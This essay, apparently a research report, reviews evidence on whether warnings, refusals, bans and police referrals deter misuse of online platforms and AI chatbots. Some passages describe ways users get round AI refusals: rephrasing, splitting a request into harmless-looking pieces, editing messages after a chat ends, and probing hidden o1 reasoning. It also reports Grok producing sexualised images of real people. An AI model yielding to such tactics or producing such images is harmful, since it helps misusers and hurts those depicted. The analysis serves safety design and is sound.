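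The 82% is a poor estimate of how many people gave up. A session in these records is the history attached to one browser cookie, and it can cover a few minutes or several months. Someone who returns in a private window or on another device starts a new session, so one person who made five forbidden searches could be counted as five people who each made one.

Even without a warning, many sessions would have contained only one forbidden search. About 800,000 sessions began with a forbidden search, and 92% of these triggered only one warning, compared with 76% of the others, although users who began this way might be expected to be the most determined. They had far fewer chances to repeat the offence, because their single-warning sessions averaged fewer than three searches, compared with 40 for the other users. The warning may have put them off searching, or private browsing may have cut their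 records short.

Scanlan and colleagues also divided each session's searches into four equal parts. Forbidden searches became less common in the later parts, but the change was small in sessions with several warnings, and in those with eight or more, forbidden searches were no less common in the last part than in the first. The decline is also weak evidence of deterrence, since people may begin with what they came for and then move on to other things.

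Users who began with a forbidden search usually stayed on the site after the warning and opened about as many video pages as other users. Pornhub had a lot of legal material somewhat like what they wanted, and this may have done as much as the warning to keep them from trying again. Similarly, most of the abusive Alexa users stopped once the bot gave them something else to talk about. But the records cover only Pornhub, so some of these users may also have continued their search elsewhere.

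### Who accepted the offer of help?

The 2.8 million displays led to 1,656 requests for information, 490 visits to the Stop It Now website and 68 identified calls or chats with its helpline, from 46 people. That is about one request per 1,700 displays, one visit per 5,600 and one call or chat per 41,000. The count of calls and chats is probably too low, because helpline staff could count only people who mentioned the warning or the chatbot.

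Like the clicks on the Dutch police's ads, these numbers are a poor measure of deterrence, because the offer of help in the Australian trial deterred people whether or not they contacted the service.

Judging by these numbers, a refusal with a helpline number will bring few people to the helpline. The numbers were low partly for practical reasons. The chatbot was busiest at about 10 p.m., when the helpline had already closed, and it coped badly with people who typed instead of pressing buttons. About half of the typed conversations in the sample that Scanlan and colleagues examined went wrong in some way. Many users insisted that they had done nothing wrong, and one asked why he liked young girls, which the scripted answers could not address. A current AI model is available at any hour and could respond to such a question much better.

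Requests for information also fell faster than the number of displays, especially after the first three months. Scanlan and colleagues suspect that many of the later displays went to people who had already seen the message, and they recommend changing its content and appearance from time to time. An AI system could easily vary the wording of its refusals, which might hold people's attention for longer but could also make them think the decision itself varies.

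According to the helpline's notes, several callers were panicking and thought they were on a watch list or about to go to prison. So even a message that mainly offers confidential help can frighten people as a threat would, at least when it also mentions the law. Others were angry and wanted the staff to remove the warning so they could carry on. Some callers were disgusted at the suggestion that they had looked for child abuse images, and one chatbot user wrote that he had searched for "child" by accident. Some of the listed terms are ambiguous, so at least a few of these people were probably telling the truth.

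### Newer experiments

Takano, Nishiguchi and Toriumi (2025), in *Reducing sexual predation and victimization through warnings and awareness among high-risk users*, tested warnings in a randomised trial, which the Pornhub project did not do. They sent warnings to people at high risk, whereas Pornhub responds to a particular search. An AI provider could take either approach, by replying to a single forbidden request or by contacting users whose behaviour over time looks dangerous. Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* (2026) reports a large-scale experiment on warnings about child abuse images and argues that they can interrupt and prevent abuse.

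AI companies also warn users who request sexual material involving children, but no published trial seems to have tested whether the wording of those warnings affects what the users do next.

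## Warnings to abusive users on Twitter and Reddit

In *Short of Suspension*, Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues (2021) warned Twitter users that they might lose their accounts for hate speech, a different offence from misusing an AI. They randomly varied the wording of the warning and tracked the users' language for a month.

### Warnings from a stranger

To make the threat believable, Yildirim and colleagues wanted to warn people who followed someone Twitter had just suspended. In July 2020 they collected 600,000 tweets containing words from a list of hateful terms. They picked 5,754 users who had posted these tweets from accounts less than seven months old, reasoning that Twitter was more likely to suspend new accounts, and saved lists of their followers. Within two weeks Twitter had suspended 59 of the 5,754 users. The experiment used 4,327 followers of 27 of the suspended users. Each of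 these followers had used a listed word in at least 3% of their own tweets.

The researchers randomly assigned these people to seven groups of roughly 600 to 700. Six of the groups each received a different warning, and the seventh received none. The researchers sent the warnings from accounts they had created, each with about 100 followers. The warnings were public because Twitter users can block private messages from strangers. Every warning named the suspended account and said the sender suspected it had been suspended for hateful language.

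The rest of the message varied. *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds*, a summary by the researchers' centre at New York University, gives some of the wording. Two messages differed in how much users could lose if suspended. One mentioned only a temporary suspension, while the other warned that users might lose their "posts, friends and followers" and never get the account back. Another two differed in how credible the threat seemed, and the last two in how legitimate the sender seemed. The more legitimate version was polite. It began "I understand that you have every right to express yourself" and then asked the user to keep in mind that hate speech can lead to a suspension.

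In the week after a warning, the share of a user's tweets that contained a hateful word fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points from about 7%, a relative drop of 10%. For someone who posts eight tweets a day, that means about 3.5 hateful tweets a week instead of 3.9. The effect had disappeared a month after the warning.

### Was the polite warning better?

The polite message reduced hateful tweets by 15% to 20%, the largest effect of the six messages. Popular Science put this result in its headline, *Polite warnings are surprisingly good at reducing hate speech on social media*. The experiment gives decent evidence that a polite warning works for a week, but only weak evidence that it works better than a blunt one. Before the experiment, Yildirim and colleagues had committed to comparing the stronger and weaker message within each of three pairs, and none of these comparisons showed a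 reliable difference. The largest of six estimates from fairly small groups is also likely to be somewhat too high.

Some other research has found something similar. *Perceiving and Countering Hate* (2024) describes a 2021 experiment in which people replied to xenophobic tweets with empathy, humour or a warning of the consequences. Only empathy made the original posters more likely to delete their tweets. The honeypot experiments also provided weak evidence that a polite request worked better than a threat. An AI provider probably loses little deterrence by being polite, and may gain some.

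Stressing what users would lose if they were suspended looked like the least effective approach. Neither of the two messages that did this had an effect distinguishable from zero on its own. Users with more followers, who had more to lose, did not respond more strongly, and anonymous users did not respond less. Evidence from Wikipedia also suggests that severity matters little. According to *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (2019), users blocked for more than a day were about as likely to break the rules again as those with shorter blocks, though more of them quit within a month (30% compared with 24%). However, administrators presumably give longer blocks to worse offenders, which could hide a deterrent effect.

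Something in the warning other than fear of losing the account may have changed people's language. Yildirim and colleagues suggest that the messages may simply have made people think about their words. Joshua Tucker, one of the researchers, told Popular Science that realising somebody is watching may be enough, or that news of the suspension may have been a wake-up call. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because all six messages combined attention from a stranger, news of a suspension and a threat. A seventh message that only remarked on the user's language would have helped to separate them.

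The warnings drew more than 200 reactions. Some people were angry, and others wanted to know which tweets had prompted the message. Even so, none of the estimates showed an increase in hateful language, which is some evidence against a strong backlash from reactance. Yildirim and colleagues caution that people might react worse to a warning from a large company than to one from a fellow user. This may matter for AI refusals, which come from a company.

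### Why the effect faded

The warnings were honest, but the risk they described was small. Twitter had suspended only about 1% of the new, hateful accounts in two weeks, and the risk was probably lower still for the people warned, whose accounts were six years old on average. Almost all of them would have kept their accounts through the following month and learned that suspension was unlikely. They may also have forgotten the warning, which was a single tweet from a stranger.

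Repeating a message may help its effect last. In *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026) studied 73,136 Nigerian users of X (formerly Twitter) who had engaged with ethnic hate speech. For 20 weeks, they targeted half of these users with paid advertisements in which Nigerian celebrities spoke out against ethnic hatred. Users reached by the advertisements saw them about 50 times each. Hate posts fell by 2.5% across the targeted half and by an estimated 5.5% among people who saw at least one advertisement. About three quarters of the reduction lasted for the next four months.

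This result is less impressive than it seems, because the target group's total posting fell by 4.6%. The share of posts that were hateful, which Yildirim and colleagues measured, therefore probably did not fall. The campaign seems to have made people post less without making their posts kinder. It also had no reliable effect on the more hateful half of the users.

### A prompt before posting

One drawback of repetition is that people get used to the message. Twitter encountered this problem when it tested a prompt that appeared just before someone posted an offensive reply. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports the experiment, which covered 219,052 users over six weeks in early 2021. Half of the users saw a screen asking whether they wanted to review their reply whenever an algorithm classed it as offensive. The prompt contained no threat, and users could edit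 the reply, delete it or post it unchanged.

People posted the reply unchanged 69% of the time, edited it 22% of the time and dropped it 9% of the time. In a sample of 100 edited replies, only 37% had become less offensive. Another 23% had not meaningfully changed, and in 18% the user had disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks. Similarly, when users rephrase a request that an AI has refused, some remove the harmful part and others only hide it.

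The experiment also provides a count, missing for AI refusals, of how many people offended again after an automated message. The table shows how many users wrote at least a given number of offensive replies during the six weeks.

| Offensive replies | Users without prompts | Users with prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 109,446 | 109,394 | 0% |
| 2 or more | 41,532 | 39,731 | −4.3% |
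| 3 or more | 21,979 | 20,164 | −8.3% |
| 4 or more | 13,885 | 12,294 | −11.5% |
| 5 or more | 9,450 | 8,232 | −12.9% |

Without prompts, 38% of the users wrote a second offensive reply, compared with 36% with prompts. The gap is wider in the lower rows of the table because users there had seen more prompts and so had more chances to change their behaviour. (Katsaros and colleagues put the last difference at 20% in their discussion, but their counts give 13%.) The prompts led users to post 6.4% fewer offensive replies, without reducing the total number of replies. This is encouraging for legitimate use, since people kept taking part in conversations.

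Users dropped 11% of replies the first time they saw the prompt, and a smaller share each time after that. People who went on to see five or more prompts were just as likely to drop their first reply as people who saw only one, so even frequent offenders could be influenced at first. Katsaros and colleagues recommend changing the wording and design from time to time, as does the evaluation of the Pornhub warning.

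To detect an effect as small as a 4.3% fall in retries, an AI provider would need about 8,500 refused users for each version of a message, compared with 1,600 for a 10% fall.

### Deletion with a warning

Twitter's prompt left users free to go ahead, whereas a refusal withholds what the user wants. Facebook's automatic deletion of comments is more like a refusal. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) analysed 412 million comments from American adults in the summer of 2022. Facebook's software scored each comment for how likely it was to break the rules on violence and incitement. It hid comments above a certain score from most readers, and above a higher score it deleted the comment and sent the author a warning.

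Comments that score just above the deletion threshold are almost the same as those just below it. Comparing what the users who posted them did next is therefore nearly as good as a randomised trial, at least for borderline comments.

First-time offenders whose comments narrowly escaped deletion had an average of 0.23 further comments hidden or deleted in the next week. Deletion and a warning lowered that number by 0.12, or about half, partly because people commented about a third less that week. Over 28 days, there was no reliable difference in how much the two groups commented, but the warned users broke the rules 0.19 fewer times on average.

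About 60% of the four-week reduction in rule-breaking happened in the first week. The effect seems to have weakened after that, though the estimates are imprecise. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues describe the effect as long-lasting, but their figures are running totals, so the later ones include the first week's reduction. That early reduction did last, in the sense that users did not commit extra offences later to make up for it.

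Facebook suspended repeat offenders from posting for a day, in addition to the deletion and warning. Their later offences fell by a similar amount, so the suspension had no obvious extra effect. The comparison is rough, because repeat offenders may be harder to deter.

Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on what its author did next. One likely reason is that hiding, unlike deletion, came without a warning. The same problem could arise when an AI system partially complies with a request and doesn't mention that it left something out. However, the hidden comments were also milder than the deleted ones, and the study cannot separate the effect of a deletion from the effect of its warning.

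The effect of the Facebook warning probably lasted longer than that of the warnings from strangers on Twitter because Facebook had already removed the user's comment, which gave the user reason to believe the threat. An AI provider's warning should likewise be more convincing when it comes with a refusal than when it comes with a helpful answer.

As with the Pornhub searches, users who learned to evade detection would count as reformed in all these studies. The asterisks on Twitter show that some people try to evade it.

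### Chatbots that talked to offenders

A longer conversation might do more than a one-line warning. Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this on Reddit in *Taming toxic talk*. Between August 2023 and April 2024, they invited 7,393 people from seven communities to talk to a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's models. Each person had recently had a toxic comment removed. Of the 893 who agreed, the researchers randomly assigned 553 to a conversation and the rest to a control group that had no contact with the bot.

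In the first, confrontational wave, the invitation mentioned the removed comment, and the bot asked people why they thought they had written it. Depending on the group, it then told stories, appealed to the community's rules or used no particular style. Many people became defensive and found the bot condescending. One asked, "The actual purpose of this bot is to piss me off, right?"

For the second wave, the researchers made the bot more casual and took the focus off the comment. They now invited users to talk about how people interact on Reddit. The bot opened by asking either what makes an online conversation productive or whether the person had done something online they were not proud of.

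| | Confrontational | Conversational |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | 1,995 | 5,398 |
| Accepted the invitation | 20% | 9% |
| Conversations with hostility | 29% | 11% |
| Conversations with self-reflection | 12% | 34% |
| Change in later toxic comments | None detected | None detected |

The confrontational invitation attracted twice as many people, but the conversational one did better overall. If everyone who accepted had talked to the bot, 1,000 confrontational invitations would have led to about 24 reflective conversations and 58 hostile ones, compared with about 31 reflective and 10 hostile for 1,000 conversational invitations.

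The change of tone may not fully explain the improvement. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two waves. Someone who accepts an invitation to discuss a removed comment may be looking for an argument. Later participants also talked to a newer model.

The conversations did not reliably change how people behaved over the following month in either wave. People who talked to the bot were no less toxic on average than the control group, their share of toxic comments was no smaller, and they were no less likely to have another comment removed. In the second wave, they were also no less likely to have Reddit suspend their accounts.

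### Why reflection did not change behaviour

Some participants may have said what they thought the bot or the researchers wanted to hear. A larger problem is that many already knew they were being toxic, so a conversation that led them to admit it would achieve little. One enjoyed venting from the safety of a keyboard, and others felt that the people they insulted had deserved it.

Toxic comments also tend to be reactions to other people's toxic comments. Someone can sincerely resolve to be kinder while talking to a patient bot, then lose their temper the next time a stranger insults them. Twitter's prompt had the advantage of appearing when the user was about to post.

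Another explanation, which Foote and colleagues find compelling, is that the people who reflected were mostly those who rarely offended. They had little bad behaviour to give up, so any improvement would be hard to see. People who had been more toxic before the experiment were more likely to have hostile conversations, which supports this explanation. But among those who talked to the bot, the reflective ones did not improve more than the others.

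The experiment could also have missed a modest effect. In the second wave, about 250 people talked to the bot and about 250 did not, so the difference in how many had another comment removed has a margin of error of up to nine percentage points. The experiment would probably not have detected a change as small as the 10% fall on Twitter. Everyone in the control group had also lost a comment, so the experiment tested only the effect of adding a conversation to a removal, not the effect of the removal itself, which seemed to be part of what worked on Facebook.

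The result suggests that AI providers cannot reliably tell from the rest of a conversation whether a refusal has deterred the user, since someone who apologises and promises not to ask again may still do so, while someone who swears at the chatbot may never come back.

### From hateful tweets to refused requests

AI refusals have some of the features that seemed to help on these platforms. They are automatic, reach the user within seconds of the attempt and usually go to an account that the provider can recognise later. The provider can therefore mention the user's record, for instance that this is the third such request it has declined. That would be more specific and harder to dismiss than anything the strangers on Twitter could say.

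Other people could see the Twitter warnings, and embarrassment may have contributed to their effect. Nobody else sees a chatbot's refusal. Public moderation can also influence bystanders, who are absent from a private conversation with an AI system. In shorter Facebook threads, deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking even by other people. However, *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) found that showing users of the neighbourhood network Nextdoor fewer offensive comments did not change how they behaved.

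Hate speech also differs from the misuse of AI. It is partly a habit of expression, and people can usually make the same point without a slur. But a man who wants an AI to help him read his former partner's messages can't get them by asking more politely. He would have to give up his aim, so a warning that changes people's language may not deter him.

The short life of these effects may matter less for him than for habitually abusive users, because a jealous impulse may pass before the warning wears off. If he would have lost interest within a week, a warning that works for a week is enough. It would be much less useful against a fraudster who needs a chatbot's help every day.

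## Account warnings, bans and police referrals at AI companies

AI providers can back up a refusal with penalties because they control the user's account and can contact the police. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has used penalties ranging from warning emails to police referrals. Its public record contains fairly good evidence of what it tells users, but much weaker evidence of what those users do next.

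### The o1 emails

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, models that reason through a problem before they answer. Users could see only a filtered version of this reasoning. Some tried to get the models to reveal the rest, and OpenAI emailed them warnings. According to PC Gamer, the company told them to "halt this activity" and threatened to remove their access to the reasoning models if they continued. Landymore, writing for Futurism, reports that OpenAI accused them of "attempting to circumvent safeguards".

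The threat was specific and came from the company that could carry it out, but it also reached people who had done nothing wrong. One user on X reported getting "the scary letter" for any prompt containing the words "reasoning trace", and ended the post with "lol". Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, received a warning in the chat after telling the model *not* to reveal its reasoning trace. The filter apparently reacted to the phrase regardless of what the user meant.

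Users reported other false alarms, and some account suspensions, in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Your prompt was flagged as potentially violating our usage policy*. Nobody has verified these reports. One user suspected that writing "my request is fine just keep going" had triggered the filter. Both people attempting misuse and honest users tired of mistaken refusals might well write that.

False alarms upset innocent people and weaken the threat of a warning. A threat deters people only to the extent that complying lowers their risk. Suppose a forbidden request has a 20% chance of bringing a warning and a harmless request on the same subject has a 15% chance. Switching to the harmless request then lowers the user's risk by only five percentage points. If harmless requests almost never brought a warning, the same 20% chance would deter about four times as much.

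OpenAI's stated reasons for hiding the model's reasoning included competitive advantage, user experience and the option of monitoring that reasoning. A user who thinks the rule protects a trade secret has little reason to feel guilty about breaking it, so only the threat is left to deter them. OpenAI does not seem to have published how many people received the threat, how many stopped or how many lost access.

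### From refusal to police referral

OpenAI's penalties now escalate in rough steps. The table combines information from the company's help page on warnings, suspensions and closures with its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) and its announcements from autumn 2026.

| Step | Typical grounds | What OpenAI tells the user |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A request for instructions or plans that could enable violence | That ChatGPT will not help, or a general answer without the operational details |
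| Warning | Harmful content, attempts to bypass safeguards, spam or phishing | The reason, and that further violations may lead to restrictions or closure |
| Temporary suspension | Seeking child abuse material, or several chats fixated on violence | What to do next, and how to appeal |
| Permanent closure | A serious violation, or repeated ones after a warning | The reason, and how to appeal |
| Police referral | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others | No notice described |

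Penalties do not always escalate one step at a time. In its 2024 report under the EU's Digital Services Act, OpenAI states that the penalty depends on factors such as the severity of the violation and the user's record, and that uploading child abuse material can lead it to terminate an account outright. For most other violations, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company typically warns the user or blocks the reply, and it bans people only in "a very limited set of circumstances".

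The entry about bypassing safeguards matters most for persistence. If the man who wants to read his former partner's messages is refused and then claims that the phone is his own, the second message may itself be a violation. In the earlier model of the decision to try again, q, the chance of a sanction, can therefore be higher for a retry than for the first attempt. A refusal could include a truthful warning that repeated attempts to get around a refusal may lead to account restrictions, without accusing him of anything for having asked once.

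The support worker who asks about spyware may also rephrase her question after a refusal. OpenAI says on its help page that it does not permanently close an account just because the user discussed a sensitive topic. That might reassure her if she read it, but it does not rule out a warning.

According to OpenAI's April 2026 post, automated systems, including classifiers and lists of blocked terms, look for signs of a violation. Trained staff then assess the flagged conversation or account in context, including any pattern over time, and can dismiss the flag. If someone splits a request into five innocent-looking pieces, a filter that judges one message at a time might miss it. A reviewer who reads all five might catch it, but only if the conversation or account has been flagged first.

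OpenAI writes that its enforcement actions, including bans for violence, mostly happen directly between the company and the user, so other potential misusers rarely hear of them. By contrast, a teenager in Britain could learn from a friend that the police had visited over an online attack. Teenagers on ChatGPT are a partial exception, because parents with linked accounts now get a notification if their child breaks the rules on violence, as Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*. A teenager may fear a conversation with a parent more than losing access to the chatbot.

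### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, a ChatGPT user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the killer eight months earlier. Its vice president of global policy gave the company's account of events in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026).

OpenAI's automated system detected the account, and human reviewers considered whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. They closed it in June 2025 but did not tell the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". After the shooting, once the killer's name was public, OpenAI discovered that the same person had used a second ChatGPT account. Its system for spotting banned users who return had missed this person. OpenAI then reported the second account to the police.

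O'Leary promised that OpenAI would keep refining its referral criteria with the Canadian government and outside experts, and would set up direct contacts with Canadian police. ChatGPT would direct people who needed help to local services. The company would also get better at detecting people who return after a ban, prioritizing the most dangerous, and would periodically review the thresholds at which its automated systems flag violent activity.

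OpenAI had already made the most important change, loosening its criteria so that it could refer someone who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. She dated the work with experts on these criteria to "several months" before the letter, so the company may have adopted them before the shooting. But the new criteria help with old cases only if someone reviews those cases again, and O'Leary did not promise that in the letter.

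The case complicates the rule that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity. OpenAI detected the first account, reviewed it and punished its owner, as certainty requires. But Nagin adds that a certain consequence deters people only if it is unpleasant, and losing a ChatGPT account is a small loss to somebody who can open another one. The chance of detection on the second account was also evidently much lower.

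It is less clear that the ban failed to deter misuse. The letter does not give the date the second account was opened or describe how its owner used it. If the owner asked only harmless questions, the ban may have stopped the forbidden requests, but that would not have protected the people of Tumbler Ridge. A frightening message could stop someone from discussing violence with a chatbot without stopping them from committing it, and so remove the only visible sign of danger.

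A single case also cannot show what a different message would have done. A notice that mentioned the police might have made the person abandon the plan, hide it better or do nothing differently. A referral might have led an officer to visit and prevent the attack, or nobody might have acted on it. To find out whether any message helps, researchers would need to know what happened to everyone else who was banned, including the many who never hurt anyone and never appeared in the news.

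Those other people also make it hard to decide whom to refer to the police. Suppose OpenAI bans 10,000 people over violent conversations, and ten of them are planning an attack. Criteria that flag nine of those ten and only 2% of the rest would also refer about 200 people who were not planning an attack. Reviewers in June 2025 had to distinguish the Tumbler Ridge account from a large number of similar accounts, though it looks like an obvious referral in hindsight.

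### New accounts after a ban

Rising penalties depend on recognising people when they return. Suppose a provider detects one misuse attempt in ten and bans a person at the third detection. Someone who keeps the same account makes 30 attempts on average before the ban. If he opens a new account after every warning and the provider never links the accounts, he always counts as a first offender and can continue indefinitely. If the provider recognises half of his new accounts, and an unrecognised one starts with a clean record, he makes 70 attempts on average before the ban, so even fairly unreliable recognition is much better than none.

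OpenAI's April post describes banning a user's other accounts and trying to stop them from opening new ones. It does not explain how, but *Build with child safety in mind*, OpenAI's guide for companies that build products on its models, suggests using usernames, email addresses and device identifiers to ban people who seek child abuse material, and watching for those who return. A banned user can replace an email address in a minute but would have to pay for a new phone or laptop.

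People also use OpenAI's models through other companies' apps, where OpenAI might otherwise see only the company's account. The guide therefore recommends attaching a stable code to each user's requests, such as one made by scrambling their email address. This lets OpenAI and the app's developer trace misuse to one person. It also protects the app's other users, who could lose access if OpenAI penalized the whole company.

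The threat of a ban does not necessarily work better on users who would presumably miss their accounts more, such as subscribers with years of saved conversations. On Twitter, users with more followers did not respond more strongly to warnings about suspension, although they had more to lose.

A police referral applies to the person rather than the account, so mentioning it could have some effect on people who treat accounts as disposable, if they believe the company knows who they are. The Tumbler Ridge case gives them some reason to doubt that, since OpenAI connected the two accounts only after it had a name to search for.

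### Ending the conversation

OpenAI has added penalties that are milder and much faster than a ban. On 30 October 2026 it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI may also temporarily pause an account after ChatGPT has ended several of the user's chats. By November, OpenAI's help page pointed users to guidance on both measures.

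Closing a chat might help even if it doesn't frighten the user, because it removes the earlier concessions that, as Salmani and Lewis suggest, make a model more likely to give way again. But the closure barely inconveniences the user, which is presumably why OpenAI added the pause. The pause makes the fourth or fifth closure more inconvenient than the first, so it specifically penalises users who keep trying.

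In August 2025, Anthropic let two of its Claude models end a conversation when a user kept making harmful requests or abusing the model, but only after attempts to redirect the conversation had failed. The main purpose was to protect the models, in case they have interests that abuse could harm. The user could immediately start a new chat, or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

Letting users edit earlier messages after a chat has been ended is a weaker safeguard than making them start a new one. A user can return to just before the message that ended the chat, keep any help the model had already given, and try a milder version of that message. If Salmani and Lewis are right about the role of such earlier help, this user is more likely to succeed than someone who has to start again.

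The two companies also disagreed about when a model should end a conversation. Anthropic instructed Claude not to do so if the user might be about to harm themselves or somebody else, so Claude would keep talking to the sort of person whose chat OpenAI's new feature is meant to close. A long conversation can feed a fixation or reveal useful details, but it also gives the model a chance to calm an angry person or give them a helpline number. Whether continuing does more good than harm probably depends on how well the model handles such conversations, and neither company seems to have published a comparison.

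### A 24-hour pause

OpenAI has gone further with people who look for child abuse material, announcing new measures on 16 November 2026 in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), a warning interrupts the attempt, describes the consequences and points the user to help. OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, except for the specialist support. Further violations can lead to longer pauses and eventually to account closure or a report to the authorities.

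Like the Pornhub intervention, this combines a block, a legal warning and an offer of help. OpenAI's advisers included the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, which also contributed to the Pornhub intervention, and Joel Scanlan, who led the evaluation of the Pornhub chatbot. The main difference is that a ChatGPT user cannot send another request from the same account until the next day, whereas someone who triggered the Pornhub warning could search again immediately, and many did.

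The user also receives a small penalty immediately, which should make the threat of a larger one easier to believe. Deleting the comment probably did the same for Facebook's warnings.

Everyone who gets the warning also gets the pause, so it will be hard to tell which one causes any fall in repeated attempts. Retries on the account will be close to zero for the first 24 hours whatever the wording of the message, so a useful count would have to start on the second day. It would also have to include new accounts, which a determined user could open during the pause.

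OpenAI could separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the pause by keeping the pause for everyone and varying the message. Half of the users might see a message that leads with the legal consequences, and the other half one that leads with confidential help. Both kinds of message deterred people in the Australian trials, but those trials used legal pornography and recorded only one encounter per person. OpenAI could test both messages in ChatGPT on people attempting the real offence and follow them for months.

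### How likely is a penalty?

OpenAI has told the public for some time that it monitors conversations. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* covered an earlier post in which the company disclosed that human reviewers read flagged chats about harming others and can report imminent threats to the police. The published figures give some idea of the actual risk to users, which may differ from the risk they infer from such statements.

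| What OpenAI counted | Period in 2026 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals to police or other authorities over possible violence | July–September | Over 200 |
| Child safety reports to the US clearing house NCMEC | January–June | 126,597 |
| Government requests for the content of users' accounts | January–June | 146 |
| Government requests for other user data | January–June | 620 |
| Emergency government requests | January–June | 28 |

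The first figure comes from the 30 October announcement, and the others from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. NCMEC, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, passes reports on to the police.

OpenAI thus made about two referrals a day over violence and sent about 700 child safety reports a day. This is partly because a violence referral requires an imminent and credible risk, which takes judgement, while OpenAI reports child abuse material whenever it identifies it. There are also fewer people involved than reports, because OpenAI may submit several reports about the same user or image and includes follow-up reports in the total, according to its child safety report for early 2025. Even so, someone who uploads child abuse images to ChatGPT is probably far more likely to face a police investigation than someone who asks it about hurting a neighbour.

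The risk of being referred to police for violence is tiny when averaged over all users. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, according to O'Leary's letter. With 200 million, 200 referrals in a quarter would be one per million users. But that average includes people who use ChatGPT for recipes and homework. If one user in 10,000 had sought help with violence, each of those 20,000 people would have had a 1% chance of being referred. If only 1,000 people had, the chance would have been 20%. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which figure is closer, and OpenAI knows only about the attempts it detects.

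Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI also did not give a figure for any earlier quarter, name the countries involved or reveal how many referrals led to arrests. The company claimed that referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a farmer in Brazil who allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to murder his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted the Brazilian authorities. The man denies guilt through his lawyer, who objects that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

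The Brazilian case does not seem to be one of the 200. The farmer left custody on 13 August after 54 days, so if he was held continuously, the police arrested him around 20 June, and the referral must have come before the third quarter began. The case still shows that a referral can lead to disruption, in which the police step in before an attack. Disruption can save lives even if it deters no one. A referral can deter other users only if they hear about it and believe that it could happen to them.

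Anthropic has reportedly made two police referrals, compared with 200 by OpenAI. ChatGPT has far more users, and the companies may use different criteria for referral, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic is more reluctant to involve the police.

A user who reads "we monitor conversations" can't tell how likely he is to be flagged, penalized or referred to the police, and these chances differ widely. Automated systems probably check a very large share of chats. Staff read only the chats that the systems flag, and only some of those lead to a penalty. Suppose the software flags 40% of forbidden requests about violence, reviewers confirm and penalize half of those, and one confirmed case in 50 goes to the police. A person who makes one such request then has a 20% chance of a penalty and a 0.4% chance of a referral. A notice that let him think a police officer reads every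 message would greatly exaggerate the chance of a referral and, as with any empty threat, he would gradually find that out.

A more accurate notice can still be forceful. It could say, "Automated systems check conversations, and trained staff review the ones they flag." That is close to what OpenAI's post describes, and ten unpunished attempts would not disprove it. A notice could also tell someone who has already received a warning that the warning is on his account's record. This is true and specific, and it applies to him more than to the support worker.

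### Do warned users offend again?

None of these figures measures how many people stop after a warning. OpenAI's transparency page has no counts of warnings or repeat violations. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that the October announcement gave no numbers for chats ended or accounts paused or banned.

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, covering July to December 2026, is due in early 2027. The report is supposed to include data on how effective the company's safeguards are, but Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to reporting any particular measure, such as the number of bans or of chats ended automatically.

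The most useful number for judging warnings would be the share of warned users who break the rules again within, say, 30 days, including on other accounts the company can link to them. That share would still need to be compared with the share for users who weren't warned because, as on Pornhub, some of the people who stopped might have done so without a warning.

OpenAI could get fairly good evidence on whether warnings deter repeated misuse without withholding them from anyone dangerous. If its classifiers score each conversation and it sends a warning when the score passes a threshold, the company could compare users just above and just below that threshold, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did for Facebook's deletions. The comparison would cover only borderline users, who are probably easier to deter than someone planning an attack, but they are also the users for whom a warning is most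 likely to be OpenAI's only response.

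## Grok in January 2026: a threat of punishment while the tool still complied

In January 2026 the social network X threatened users without reliably refusing their requests, whereas OpenAI's 24-hour pause combines a threat with a refusal. X users were getting the chatbot Grok to produce sexualised images of real people, mostly women. X warned that it would punish anyone who used Grok to make illegal content, but Grok kept producing the images for days afterwards.

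X's sister company xAI develops Grok. People can tag the @Grok account in a public thread on X, where everyone can see the reply and any image in it. They can also chat with Grok privately inside X, or use its separate app and website. Most of the misuse that drew attention happened in public, so outsiders could count the images, which they can't do with a private chatbot.

### The order of events

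The most precise dates for the changes to Grok come from the companies' submissions to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, as reported in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). The table adds events from a policy brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), and a New York Times analysis by Conger, Freedman and Thompson, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026).

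| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23–24 December | xAI adds an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's |
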